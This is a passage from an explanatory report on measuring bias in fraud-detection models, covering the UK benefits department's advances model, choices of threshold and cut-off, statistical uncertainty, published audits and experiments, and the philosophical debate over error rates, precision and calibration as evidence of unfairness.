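The assessment followed a long argument over secrecy. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that a system for detecting fraud in advances discriminated against older people, disabled people and certain nationalities. The department promised the committee that it would publish its fairness analyses. The charity later obtained an internal analysis from February 2024 under freedom of information rules. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis had found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had redacted the details, so readers couldn't tell which groups the model referred more often.

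After the July 2025 assessment, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, described claimants aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals as "over-referred". The evidence differs between the two groups. Referrals of people aged 45 and over were less likely to be right than referrals of those aged 35 to 44, so the model flagged many of them on weaker grounds. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be right as any others, so the case for calling them over-referred depends on the extra wrong referrals among honest applicants.

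Other critics questioned whether the model's benefits justify the burden on claimants. According to Schofield's letter, the model led caseworkers to reject about 7,000 requests in three years and directly saved less than £5 million. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project said this raised questions about whether the model was proportionate (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department didn't tell Trendall whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model.

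Whether the model is proportionate also depends on its precision. If caseworkers confirmed 50% of referrals, they reviewed 7,000 requests that they then approved, in addition to the 7,000 they rejected. If they confirmed 10%, they reviewed 63,000 requests that they then approved. Precision could be low even if the model is about three times as effective as random selection, as the department says, because three times a very low fraud rate is still low.

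Amnesty International objected to the missing data, warning in evidence quoted by Trendall that the department may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination and may be using that limitation to excuse itself from its legal duties. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* called for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias, and estimated that the advances model had assessed about a million people in a year. The department answers such criticism by saying that a person always makes the final decision. That protects honest claimants from some wrong refusals, but not from wrong referrals, which happen before the caseworker sees the request.

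The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, later looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality. In August 2026, it decided to take no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). The department had shown it classified information, and the IMA was satisfied that the model didn't use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor.

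This is reassuring about deliberate use of nationality, but the gap in referrals remains. A model can refer one nationality more often because of other facts that differ between nationalities, such as how long someone has had a British address. The authority also concluded that the European citizens it protects weren't at greater risk of disadvantage. The department's figures combine these citizens with all other non-UK nationals, so the conclusion may be true, but the published ratio of 2.27 doesn't support it.

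On 10 July 2026, the department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about its assessment of the model's effectiveness. The committee published the letter, DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on 3 September. The following month, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, what share were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained no rates, either overall or by group. The department said it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to a caseworker for a payment decision.

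The department is now testing AI on a much larger task. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that a new model would help choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether claims are correct. Staff would still make every decision. Before this test, reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they checked in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office, while 24% of claims in a random sample for the department's annual statistics had errors.

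That comparison makes the targeted reviews look worse than random selection, but the random-sample figure includes any error of 10p or more, while reviewers look for larger ones. Precision in a fairness audit also depends on which errors staff count. If they record 10p errors for one group and overlook them for another, the model will appear more precise for the first group even if it selects claims equally well for both.

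## Setting the threshold and judging the size of a gap

Two auditors can examine the same model and payments and disagree about whether the model treats two groups equally. Their conclusions depend on where they set the threshold, whether they measure the gap in percentage points or in relative terms, and how large a gap they accept. Chance also affects the result, especially when a group has few frauds.

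### One threshold or one for each group

If the bank applies one threshold to everybody, the auditor can use that. Otherwise, the auditor can pick the threshold at which the model has a chosen FP ratio (genuine payments stopped per fraud caught) across all customers, or find a separate threshold for each group at which that group's FP ratio equals the chosen number.

These methods can give very different results. In the invented example, the two methods agree because both groups have an FP ratio of 5 at the bank's threshold. But suppose the bank becomes stricter about false alarms and wants an FP ratio of 2.

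| | A, shared threshold | B, shared threshold | A, own threshold | B, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 480 | 180 | 500 | 140 |
| Genuine payments declined | 840 | 480 | 1,000 | 280 |
| FP ratio | 1.75 | 2.67 | 2 | 2 |
| TPR | 48% | 45% | 50% | 35% |
| FPR | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.10% | 0.14% |

With a shared threshold, the gap in true positive rate (TPR) is 3 percentage points, and Group B's main problem is false alarms. With separate thresholds, the gap is 15 points, because the auditor has to raise Group B's threshold to bring its FP ratio down to 2, and the model then catches fewer of the frauds against that group. The model is worse at telling fraud from genuine payments in Group B, and the threshold determines whether this shows up mostly as false alarms or as missed fraud.

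Separate thresholds help diagnose the model, even if the bank uses a shared one. But fixing the FP ratio only fixes precision, at 33% here. The false positive rate (FPR) is still higher in Group B because more of its payments are fraudulent.

Fixing the FP ratio also favours the group with more fraud. Suppose the model separates fraud from genuine payments equally well in both groups, so they share an ROC curve, say FPR = TPR¹⁰. At an FP ratio of 5, the model would catch 56% of frauds in Group A, with an FPR of 0.28%, and 60% in Group B, with an FPR of 0.60%. Flags are right more often where fraud is more common, so Group B's threshold can go lower before the FP ratio reaches 5. An auditor who fixed FPR instead would find no gap in TPR.

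### Raw and normalised gaps

At the bank's original threshold, the FPR gap between the two groups is 0.003 as a raw difference but 0.50 after normalisation. Normalising is less helpful when both rates are high. If the model catches 96% of frauds in one group and 92% in another, the TPR gap is 0.04 raw and 0.042 normalised. The model misses 4% and 8% of frauds respectively, a normalised gap of 0.50. An auditor who normalises the TPR gap should therefore also normalise the gap in the share of fraud missed.

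A raw gap can also be small because the model performs badly for every group. If it catches 3% of frauds in one group and 1% in another, the raw gap is only 0.02, although the first group gets three times as much protection.

Even metrics with the same name can differ. Kamalaruban and colleagues add the TPR and FPR gaps to get equalized odds, while Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, uses the larger of the two. If the TPR gap is 0.04 and the FPR gap is 0.02, the first method gives 0.06 and the second 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.05, the model would fail under the first method and pass under the second.

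### How large a gap is too large

Kamalaruban and colleagues apply a cut-off of 0.05 to both raw and normalised gaps, and attribute it to *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods by Han, Chi and colleagues (2023). But the cut-off doesn't appear in the benchmark's main text. Han and colleagues ran ten trials on each dataset to see whether its gaps were large and stable enough to make it useful for testing fairness methods. Their datasets cover subjects such as income, credit, reoffending and photographs of faces, but not fraud.

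A cut-off of 0.05 is therefore best seen as a convention, and it allows very different amounts of harm depending on the metric. The next table shows how much worse off Group B could be with a gap of exactly 0.05. As before, it assumes that each missed fraud costs £150 and each wrongful decline costs £5. For normalising, it takes 60% as the higher TPR and 0.6% as the higher FPR.

| Gap of 0.05 in | Extra mistakes in Group B | Extra harm |
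|---|---|---|
| TPR, raw | 20 missed frauds | £3,000 |
| TPR, normalised | 12 missed frauds | £1,800 |
| FPR, raw | 9,980 wrongful declines | £49,900 |
| FPR, normalised | 60 wrongful declines | £300 |

On the raw scale, the cut-off is far too lenient for FPR. On the normalised scale, it is stricter for FPR than for TPR.

The best-known alternative is the four-fifths rule from American employment law. If an employer selects applicants from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, that can be initial evidence of illegal discrimination. A ratio of 80% equals a normalised gap of 0.20, so the rule allows a gap four times as large as a normalised cut-off of 0.05 does.

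Fairlearn's guide warns that researchers often misapply this rule. Even in an employment case, passing or failing it doesn't prove whether the employer discriminated. According to the guide, the rule has no validity outside American employment law. Researchers still use it, and not only for selection rates. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), for example, accepts TPR ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 based on the rule. The Department for Work and Pensions used the same limits to decide which differences in its benefit model were "notable". By this standard, a bank could catch 60% of the frauds against one group and 48% of those against another and still pass.

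The four-fifths rule works especially badly for card payments because banks approve nearly all of them. The bank in the example approves 99.64% of Group A's payments and 99.28% of Group B's, a ratio of 0.996. To fail on approvals, it would have to decline more than 20% of Group B's payments. If the auditor compares declines instead, the ratio is 0.5 and the bank fails easily.

The rule's legal standing is also weakening. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and National Law Review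 reported a projected effective date of January 2027.

It makes more sense to set a separate cut-off for each metric before seeing the results, based on the harm a gap would cause. In the example, the FPR gap of 0.30 percentage points means about 600 extra declines in Group B, or £3,000 of harm. A TPR gap of 5 percentage points would cause the same harm. A bank that considers one of these gaps too large should also consider the other too large, unless it has reason to weigh the two kinds of harm differently.

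### The 2024 Featurespace audit

The audit by Kamalaruban and colleagues shows how much these choices matter in practice. They describe it as the first published bias audit of models for detecting transaction fraud. It compared men and women in two synthetic datasets:

- Sparkov simulates 1,000 cardholders buying from 800 merchants in 2019 and 2020. The test set had 556,000 payments by 924 cardholders, all from a later period than the training data.
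- IBMCard comes from an IBM simulation of 2,000 Americans who spend at home and abroad over several decades. The test set had 4.8 million payments.

The researchers trained models with LightGBM, a program for gradient boosting. This method, common in fraud detection, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Because fraud is rare, the researchers reduced the training data to samples in which nearly 5% of payments were fraudulent.

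With a single threshold at an overall FP ratio of 5, none of the protection gaps exceeded 0.05, even after normalisation. Gaps in precision and FPR were below 0.05 as raw differences but above 0.05 after normalisation. The metrics that combine protection and service mostly behaved like the service metrics, except for ROC AUC, which was above 0.9 for both sexes and so could not differ much between them.

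The researchers then set separate thresholds for men and women so that both groups had the same FP ratio, and repeated this for a range of ratios. At low FP ratios, the gaps in both TPR and value detection rate (VDR) rose above 0.05. At the lowest ratios, the models caught so little fraud for either sex that the gaps could shrink again.

The paper's abstract states that bias was significant in both protection and service metrics. The evidence of unequal protection comes from the second set of results, with separate thresholds, so the abstract does not contradict the first set. Someone who read only the abstract might wrongly conclude that the models protected men and women unequally under a shared threshold with an FP ratio of 5.

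IBMCard is the clearest example. At an FP ratio of 5, the normalised TPR and VDR gaps were below 0.05 with a shared threshold and above 0.05 with separate ones. The likely explanation is the same as in the invented example. With a shared threshold, precision differed between men and women, and changing the thresholds to equalise it moved some of the difference into TPR and VDR.

Different fraud rates may also explain part of the service gap in IBMCard, where the normalised difference in fraud rate between men and women was 0.101. If the TPRs are equal, a difference that large makes it almost impossible to keep the normalised gaps in precision and FPR both below 0.05. In Sparkov the difference was only 0.024, so it explains less of the service gap.

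The audit is useful mainly as a demonstration of method. Its datasets are synthetic, so any differences between men and women come from the simulation's rules and may not exist among real cardholders. Kamalaruban and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that similar findings in both datasets suggest the results are robust and generalise. The similarity is some evidence that the findings don't depend on the details of one simulation, but little evidence that they hold for real payments.

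The audit also examined only gender, so it can't show whether the models worked equally well across ages, or for older women and younger men. It presents the gaps mainly in charts, as absolute values, which makes it hard to tell how far a gap was from the cut-off or whether men or women fared worse. Its finding that service gaps became significant "only after normalization" is partly a result of using 0.05 as the cut-off for everything, since a raw FPR gap could hardly have exceeded 0.05 in a model that flags only a small share of payments.

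The paper describes 2,000 cardholders in the IBMCard data but reports 6,139 across the training, validation and test sets. The larger figure is probably the number of cards. If so, the same person's cards could be in both the training and test sets, which might make the models look better than they would be for new customers.

### Studies since 2024

Later research has added little evidence on whether real payment models protect and serve groups equally. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) grew out of a project with Mastercard, but its models predict customers' spending in different industries, and its data are also synthetic. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* deals with card fraud, but in a simulation. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) compares the false positive rates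 of financial fraud models across age, income and employment groups, which tests equal service but not equal protection. Wu's study used real card payments but didn't compare groups.

The best evidence about systems in use comes from interviews. In *Operationalizing Critical Data Approaches in Fraud Detection in Latin America*, Moritz and Kennedy (2025) interviewed 18 people who worked on fraud products at a large company, focusing on two products designed and trained mainly on North American data. Kennedy works at Mastercard. One interviewee said that a global model gave higher risk scores to people with Brazilian internet addresses, even those who had used the same address many times, because fraud is more common in Brazil. Another described a client in Fortaleza whose very poor customers often had prepaid phones, changed their SIM cards constantly and had no regular email address. The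 identity-checking product could find data on only about 5% of them.

These accounts give good reason to suspect that such products serve poorer customers worse, but Moritz and Kennedy don't report error rates by group. The Fortaleza case also suggests that if a system has no data on most members of a group, any audit metrics calculated from its records may describe only the few who are easiest to identify.

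### How much of a gap could be chance

Kamalaruban and colleagues call a gap significant if it is larger than 0.05, while statisticians call it significant if chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025), three models had FPR gaps of 0.018 to 0.029 between black and white people, all statistically significant but below the 0.05 cut-off. A large gap can also be due to chance alone, especially with fraud.

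If a metric is the share *m* of *n* independent cases, its 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

For TPR, *n* is the number of frauds. Group B has 400 frauds and a TPR of 60%, so the margin is 4.8 percentage points either way. Group A has 1,000 frauds and a margin of 3.0 points. The margin for the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{4.8^2 + 3.0^2} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

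For FPR, *n* is the number of genuine payments, which is far larger.

| | Observed gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0 points | 5.7 points |
| FPR | 0.30 points | 0.04 points |

The audit therefore provides very strong evidence of unequal service but only weak evidence of equal protection. The observed TPR gap is zero, but the true gap could plausibly be more than 5 points in either direction. If the model caught 5 points less of the fraud against Group B, an audit of this size would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant gap.

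Part of this contrast comes from the scale. The relative margins are much closer, at about 10% for the ratio of the TPRs and 7% for the ratio of the FPRs. But an error of 5.7 points in TPR represents 23 frauds against Group B, worth about £3,400, while an error of 0.04 points in FPR represents about 70 declines, or £350 of harm. A finding of "no significant gap" is therefore much less reassuring for protection than for service.

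VDR is less certain still, because a few large frauds can dominate it. If the standard deviation of fraud amounts is three times the average, 400 frauds provide only about as much information as 40 of equal size. Group B's VDR of 45% would then have a margin of error of about 15 points, and the 25-point VDR gap between the groups would have a margin of 18.

These margins hold only if payments are independent. If thieves make four attempts on each stolen card and the model flags either all four or none, 400 frauds provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin for the TPR gap doubles to 11 points. If false alarms also come in groups of four, the margin for the FPR gap doubles too, but at 0.07 points it is still far smaller than the gap.

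Training a model repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. The ten runs in the Featurespace audit used different random seeds but the same test payments, so if those payments happened to include unusually difficult frauds against women, all ten runs would be affected. Han and colleagues varied both the seeds and the split between training and test data, which captures more of the uncertainty. A bank auditing a finished model can instead resample its customers.

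*Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, is a good example of what to report. It lists the number of positive cases in each group and gives 95% intervals based on 1,000 resamples. In one of its tests, on income data, the largest racial group had 10,688 positive cases and the smallest had 124. With 124 cases, the margin of error on TPR can be almost 9 points.

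Small groups can also make a fair model look unfair. Absolute gaps can't be negative, so chance makes them larger on average. If the true TPR were 60% in both groups and Group B had 400 frauds, the average observed gap would be about 2 points. If Group B had only 40 frauds, the observed gap would exceed 5 points in about half of all audits.

Checking many groups and metrics adds to the problem. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Fairlearn and *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online guide that uses the same toolkit, both recommend correcting for this. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduces false alarms about bias but makes real gaps in protection even harder to find. With 20 comparisons, the TPR gap in the example would have to reach nearly 9 points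 to count as significant.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes audits that certify groups with no statistically significant gap from audits that flag groups with a gap above a tolerable size. Certification is risky for protection metrics because groups with little data pass most easily. A group with 40 frauds could pass with an observed TPR gap of 15 points.

It is safer to compare the whole range of plausible gaps with the largest one the bank will tolerate. Suppose the bank will accept £1,500 of extra harm to Group B, which corresponds to a TPR gap of 2.5 points or an FPR gap of 0.15 points. The FPR gap is plausibly between 0.27 and 0.34 points, so it is clearly too large. The TPR gap could be up to 5.7 points in either direction, so the audit can't tell whether it is acceptable. To show that it is below 2.5 points, the bank would need at least five times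 as many frauds from each group, even if the observed gap remained zero. It could get them by combining several years of payments, but only if the model had stayed much the same throughout.

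## What a gap does and does not show about bias

A gap too large to be chance can have several causes. The model may overstate the risk of one group's payments, criminals may attack that group more often, or the fraud against it may be harder to recognise. These causes affect the protection and service metrics differently, so an auditor who checks both can often narrow them down.

### Why the metrics can't all match

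The fraud rate *p* links precision (PPV), the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). The FP ratio, or the number of false alarms per fraud caught, equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. Substituting this into the earlier formula for the FP ratio and solving for FPR gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to study risk scores for criminal defendants. The identity follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any model and for human decisions.

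In the invented example, *p*/(1 − *p*) is about 0.001 in Group A and 0.002 in Group B. Because these values differ, the bank can match the groups on any two of the three metrics, but not on all three.

| | TPR | Precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 16.7% | 0.30% |
| Group B, matched on TPR and precision | 60% | 16.7% | 0.60% |
| Group B, matched on TPR and FPR | 60% | 28.6% | 0.30% |
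| Group B, matched on precision and FPR | 30% | 16.7% | 0.30% |

The row with equal TPR and precision is the actual result.

Chouldechova's case was COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica called it biased against black defendants. According to figures Long quotes, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the black defendants who stayed out of trouble as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that its precision was about the same for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested in the Florida county ProPublica studied, so the score could not have both equal precision and equal error rates.

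*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) proves that a weighted sum of the gaps in precision, false omission rate, TPR and FPR equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are exposed to fraud. In the invented example, this measure is the difference between Group B's share of the frauds (29%) and its share of the genuine payments (17%). The FPR gap makes up about 55% of the sum, and the gap in false omission rate accounts for the rest.

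A more accurate model has a smaller sum of gaps. Part of a gap may therefore come from a weak model, even when the groups' fraud rates differ. But gaps in opposite directions cancel when added, so a small sum doesn't guarantee that each gap is small.

### Creating gaps on purpose

The identity shows which gaps can occur together, but not what caused them. To study causes, Pombal and colleagues took more than 500,000 real bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, and assigned each applicant to one of two made-up groups, here called X and Y. They controlled how the groups differed, so they knew the source of any gap that appeared.

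For each kind of difference, the researchers made ten versions of the data. They trained six types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, with 50 different settings for each type. They used the first six months of applications for training and the last two for testing. They set the threshold so that the overall FPR was 5%, and focused on the settings that caught the most fraud, since a bank would probably choose those.

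When Group X had two or four times the fraud rate of Group Y, the models wrongly flagged more of its honest applicants but missed less of its fraud. This was probably because the models treated membership of Group X as a sign of fraud and gave all its members higher scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for that group. Hiding the group from the models balanced the error rates, but these groups were made up and had no connection with anything else in the application.

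**Fraud that is harder to recognise.** The researchers then kept the fraud rates equal and added two columns of data that separated fraud from genuine applications much better in Group Y than in Group X. Both kinds of mistake became more common in Group X. Pombal and colleagues describe Group X as having more skilful fraudsters, whom the models can't tell apart from honest members, so the honest members come under suspicion. Their example is fraudsters who impersonate older people using fake email addresses. A model that checks email addresses will then work better for applicants who claim to be older.

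Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the most robustly fair models in the other tests but the least fair in this one. A bank therefore can't assume that an algorithm will treat groups equally on one dataset because it did so on another.

Making one group much smaller than the other, down to 1% of applicants, caused no bias on average. But it made the results far less stable, so a model could look very unfair to either group in a single version of the data.

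**Wrong labels.** In one test, the researchers relabeled genuine applications from Group X as fraud in the training data until the group seemed to have twice its real fraud rate. The models then wrongly flagged more of its honest members. In another test, Group X really did have twice the fraud rate, and the researchers relabeled some of its frauds as genuine until the two groups' rates looked equal. This mostly removed the gaps in both kinds of mistake. A bank that overlooks fraud in one group could therefore unintentionally train a model that treats the groups more equally.

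The researchers tested these models against the original labels. A bank usually has to test its model with labels as flawed as the training labels, so the same harm could go undetected in a real audit.

The invented Groups A and B seem to combine two of these causes. Group B's higher fraud rate should push its FPR up and its share of missed fraud down. Its FPR is higher, but the model misses 40% of the fraud in both groups, so it must also be worse at telling fraud from genuine payments in Group B. This doesn't show up in precision, which is equal for the two groups because fraud is more common in Group B.

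### Honest applicants over 50

The Bank Account Fraud datasets show how hard it is to find the cause of a gap from FPR alone. Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of a LightGBM model on each dataset, again with an overall FPR of 5%. On the main dataset, the models that caught the most fraud flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. Since over-50s made up 23% of applicants, this implies an FPR of about 11% for them and 3% for everyone else.

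In that dataset, 1.8% of applications from over-50s were fraudulent, compared with 0.9% of the rest. By the identity, the difference in fraud rates accounts for a factor of about 2. The remaining factor of about 1.6 must come from over-50s having a higher TPR, lower precision, or both. Jesus and colleagues didn't report those metrics by age, so it isn't clear which.

The researchers also made variants of the dataset with different built-in biases. In one variant, the two age groups had equal fraud rates, and many models treated the two groups more equally. The results also varied more from model to model, perhaps because they had cut the smaller group to 10% of applicants.

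In another variant, one group had about five times the fraud rate of the other. Jesus and colleagues expected this to make the models less fair, but the FPR gap was about the same as in the main dataset. The gap was also similar in a variant where the groups had equal fraud rates but fraud was easier to recognise in one of them. An auditor who saw only the FPR gap therefore couldn't have distinguished the three datasets, even though their built-in biases were quite different.

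Whether the models were biased against over-50s is also debatable. If fraudsters often pretend to be older, an application from someone who claims to be 60 is riskier. An honest 60-year-old is then more likely to be wrongly flagged as a fraudster, but the model may have estimated the risk correctly.

### The case against using error rates

For this reason, some statisticians and philosophers argue that gaps in error rates are poor evidence of bias. Suppose a bank's model works equally well for city and rural customers. It correctly estimates a 50% risk of fraud for a few payments and no risk for the rest. The bank declines every payment with a 50% risk.

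| Per 1,000 payments | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Payments with a 50% risk, all declined | 10 | 20 |
| Frauds caught | 5 | 10 |
| Genuine payments declined | 5 | 10 |
| TPR | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 0.50% | 1.01% |

The false positive rate is twice as high for rural customers, even though the bank treats equally risky payments equally. Its scores are also calibrated by group, meaning payments with the same score are equally likely to be fraudulent whichever group they come from.

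Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that the fair approach is usually to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. The right threshold depends on the harm that each mistake causes. If a missed fraud costs £150 and a wrongful decline costs £5, declining a payment is worthwhile when

$$150 \times \text{risk} > 5 \times (1 - \text{risk}),$$

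which is true when the risk is above 3.2%. If the harms are the same in both groups, so is the best threshold. To equalise FPR in the example, the bank would have to let through some rural payments with a 50% risk or decline some city payments with no risk. The first option would expose rural customers to more theft, and the second would inconvenience city customers for nothing.

Fairness in this sense depends on how the bank treats borderline payments. FPR and precision also depend on payments far from the threshold, on which any sensible rule would make the same decision. Statisticians call this infra-marginality. Suppose Group B's customers started paying their phone and electricity bills by card, adding 199,600 genuine payments that the model never flags. The group's FPR would halve to 0.30%, even though the model would still decline the same 1,200 purchases.

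A higher FPR for a group doesn't show that the model has worse information about that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending from the COMPAS data. It was slightly better at ranking black defendants by risk than white defendants (ROC AUC of 0.76 versus 0.75), but its FPR was still much higher for black defendants. They then made the black defendants' scores less informative by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The FPRs became equal only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than random, with an AUC of 0.57.

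Long makes a similar point with a teacher who marks two classes using the same standards. In both classes, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve it, and the other 20% deserve an A. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A, and 2 of them get a B. In the second, only 10 deserve an A, and 4 of them get a B. A student in the second class who deserved an A but got a B could complain that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in the first class. Long thinks the student has a fair complaint about the mistake, but not about bias against his class.

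A gap can also have an innocent cause when fraud rates are equal. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who each receive a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. They are randomly assigned to two rooms, and an algorithm predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%. In Room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance and 8 have a 12.5% chance. In Room B, 10 have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. Ten coins are expected to land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal.

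| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads missed | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Room B does worse on all three because its coins are harder to predict, even though the algorithm reads every label the same way. Hedden considers eleven statistical tests of fairness and finds that this algorithm can fail all of them except calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, but accepts that failing one may still be some evidence of bias.

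### The case for taking error rates seriously

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman puts more weight on that evidence. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that a difference between groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives isn't unfair in itself, but gives important reasons to suspect unfairness. This makes sense for banks, because a bank that accepts many false alarms to avoid one missed fraud in one group, but only a few in another, may be giving less weight to the first group's inconvenience.

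Whether the ratio differs between groups depends on how the auditor calculates it. In both groups of the invented example, the model wrongly declines 7.5 payments for each fraud it misses. But if the auditor divides FPR by the share of fraud missed, as Hedden does when he discusses Hellman's measure, the ratio is twice as high in Group B. The ratio also differs between Hedden's two rooms, so it can raise suspicion about a fair algorithm. This fits Hellman's view that a difference in the ratio is a reason to investigate.

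Another, more direct argument for equal error rates rests on a proposal by Loi, Herlitz and Heidari that people who are alike in the respects that justify different treatment should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their social group. If honesty is what entitles a customer to have a payment approved, honest rural customers should face the same chance of a decline as honest city customers. On this view, the bank can't justify a difference by showing that it estimated the risks correctly, because an honest customer has done nothing to create the risk.

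Other critics doubt that Hedden's coins resemble real decisions. According to a reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his argument works for some systems, but error-rate tests might still be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher describes an objection by Viganò and colleagues that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas most algorithms assess a person based on how other people behaved. Fleisher answers that the labels could be based on other coins from the same factory batch, and the algorithm would still seem fair.

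The objection has some force for fraud models, because they judge honest people partly by what criminals did. How much it matters depends on who benefits from the extra caution. In card fraud, rural customers suffer the extra declines but also get the extra protection, so a single threshold may well be in their interest. In account-opening fraud, honest applicants over 50 suffer the extra refusals while the bank avoids most of the losses, so equal treatment of equal risks is a weaker defence.

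Auditors can sensibly adopt Fleisher's own view, which is that fairness metrics are all evidence whose strength depends on what else is known. If a model is calibrated and fraud rates differ between groups, an FPR gap is expected even when the model is fair, so the gap is weak evidence of bias. It would be stronger evidence if the fraud rates were equal and the model had the same information about both groups.

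Fleisher also argues that the different base rates of rearrest in the COMPAS data result from injustice, so the FPR gap is still evidence of unfairness in the wider system. A bank should likewise ask why fraud rates differ. If it requires 3DS authentication less often for one group's cards, criminals may target those cards, and the group's honest customers will then face more false alarms because of the bank's own decision.

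### How equal error rates can hide bias

Equal error rates don't prove that a model is fair, either. Suppose the bank in the city and rural example wants to drive away city customers. It declines the payments with a 50% risk, and also 5 city payments in every 1,000 that it knows are harmless.

| Per 1,000 payments | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 5 | 10 |
| Genuine payments declined | 10 | 10 |
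| TPR | 100% | 100% |
| FPR | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Precision | 33% | 50% |

The bank's error rates are equal now that it discriminates on purpose, but they were unequal when it applied the same rule to everyone. An auditor who relied on equalized odds would have approved the biased system and rejected the fair one.

Biases can also cancel out within a group. If a model declines too many payments by older women and too few by older men, its FPR for older people as a whole may look normal. Fleisher describes a starker case, in which a college selects white applicants with an accurate model and black applicants at random. The error rates for the two groups could still match by chance.

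### Why precision can mislead

Precision revealed the bias against city customers because the bank was declining their payments on weaker evidence. Economists have long used this idea to look for discrimination. Gary Becker's outcome test compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. If police search black drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, for example, they should find drugs in a smaller share of those searches. The test is attractive because researchers don't need to know everything the police knew. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) ranks it among the most popular ways of detecting discrimination.

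Precision also depends on more than the borderline cases. Suppose a bank declines every payment with a risk above 10%. Of every 100 payments it declines from younger customers, 50 have a 12% risk and 50 have a 60% risk. Of every 100 it declines from older customers, 90 have a 12% risk and 10 have a 60% risk. Precision is 36% for younger customers and 17% for older ones. The outcome test suggests bias against older customers, although the bank applies the same threshold to both groups.

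The test can also miss bias. Suppose the bank lowers the threshold for older customers to 5%. If 44 of every 100 payments it declines from them have a 6% risk of fraud and the other 56 have a 60% risk, precision is 36%, the same as for younger customers, even though the threshold for older customers is half as high.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examines 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and finds that the outcome test can give misleading results in practice. It proposes an alternative, the threshold test, which estimates the range of risks in each group and the level of suspicion at which police act. The British benefits department's comparison of confirmed referrals is also a kind of outcome test, so the nearly equal ratio for non-UK nationals doesn't show that the model held them to the same standard.

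Unlike researchers who study the police, an auditor of an automated fraud model can look up the scores and the threshold in the bank's records. The threshold test is more useful where employees decide which flagged customers to refuse, because nobody records how suspicious an employee has to be before refusing one.

### Comparing payments with the same score

The most direct check for biased scores is to compare groups' fraud rates among payments that received the same score. If one group's rate is lower, the model overstates that group's risk.

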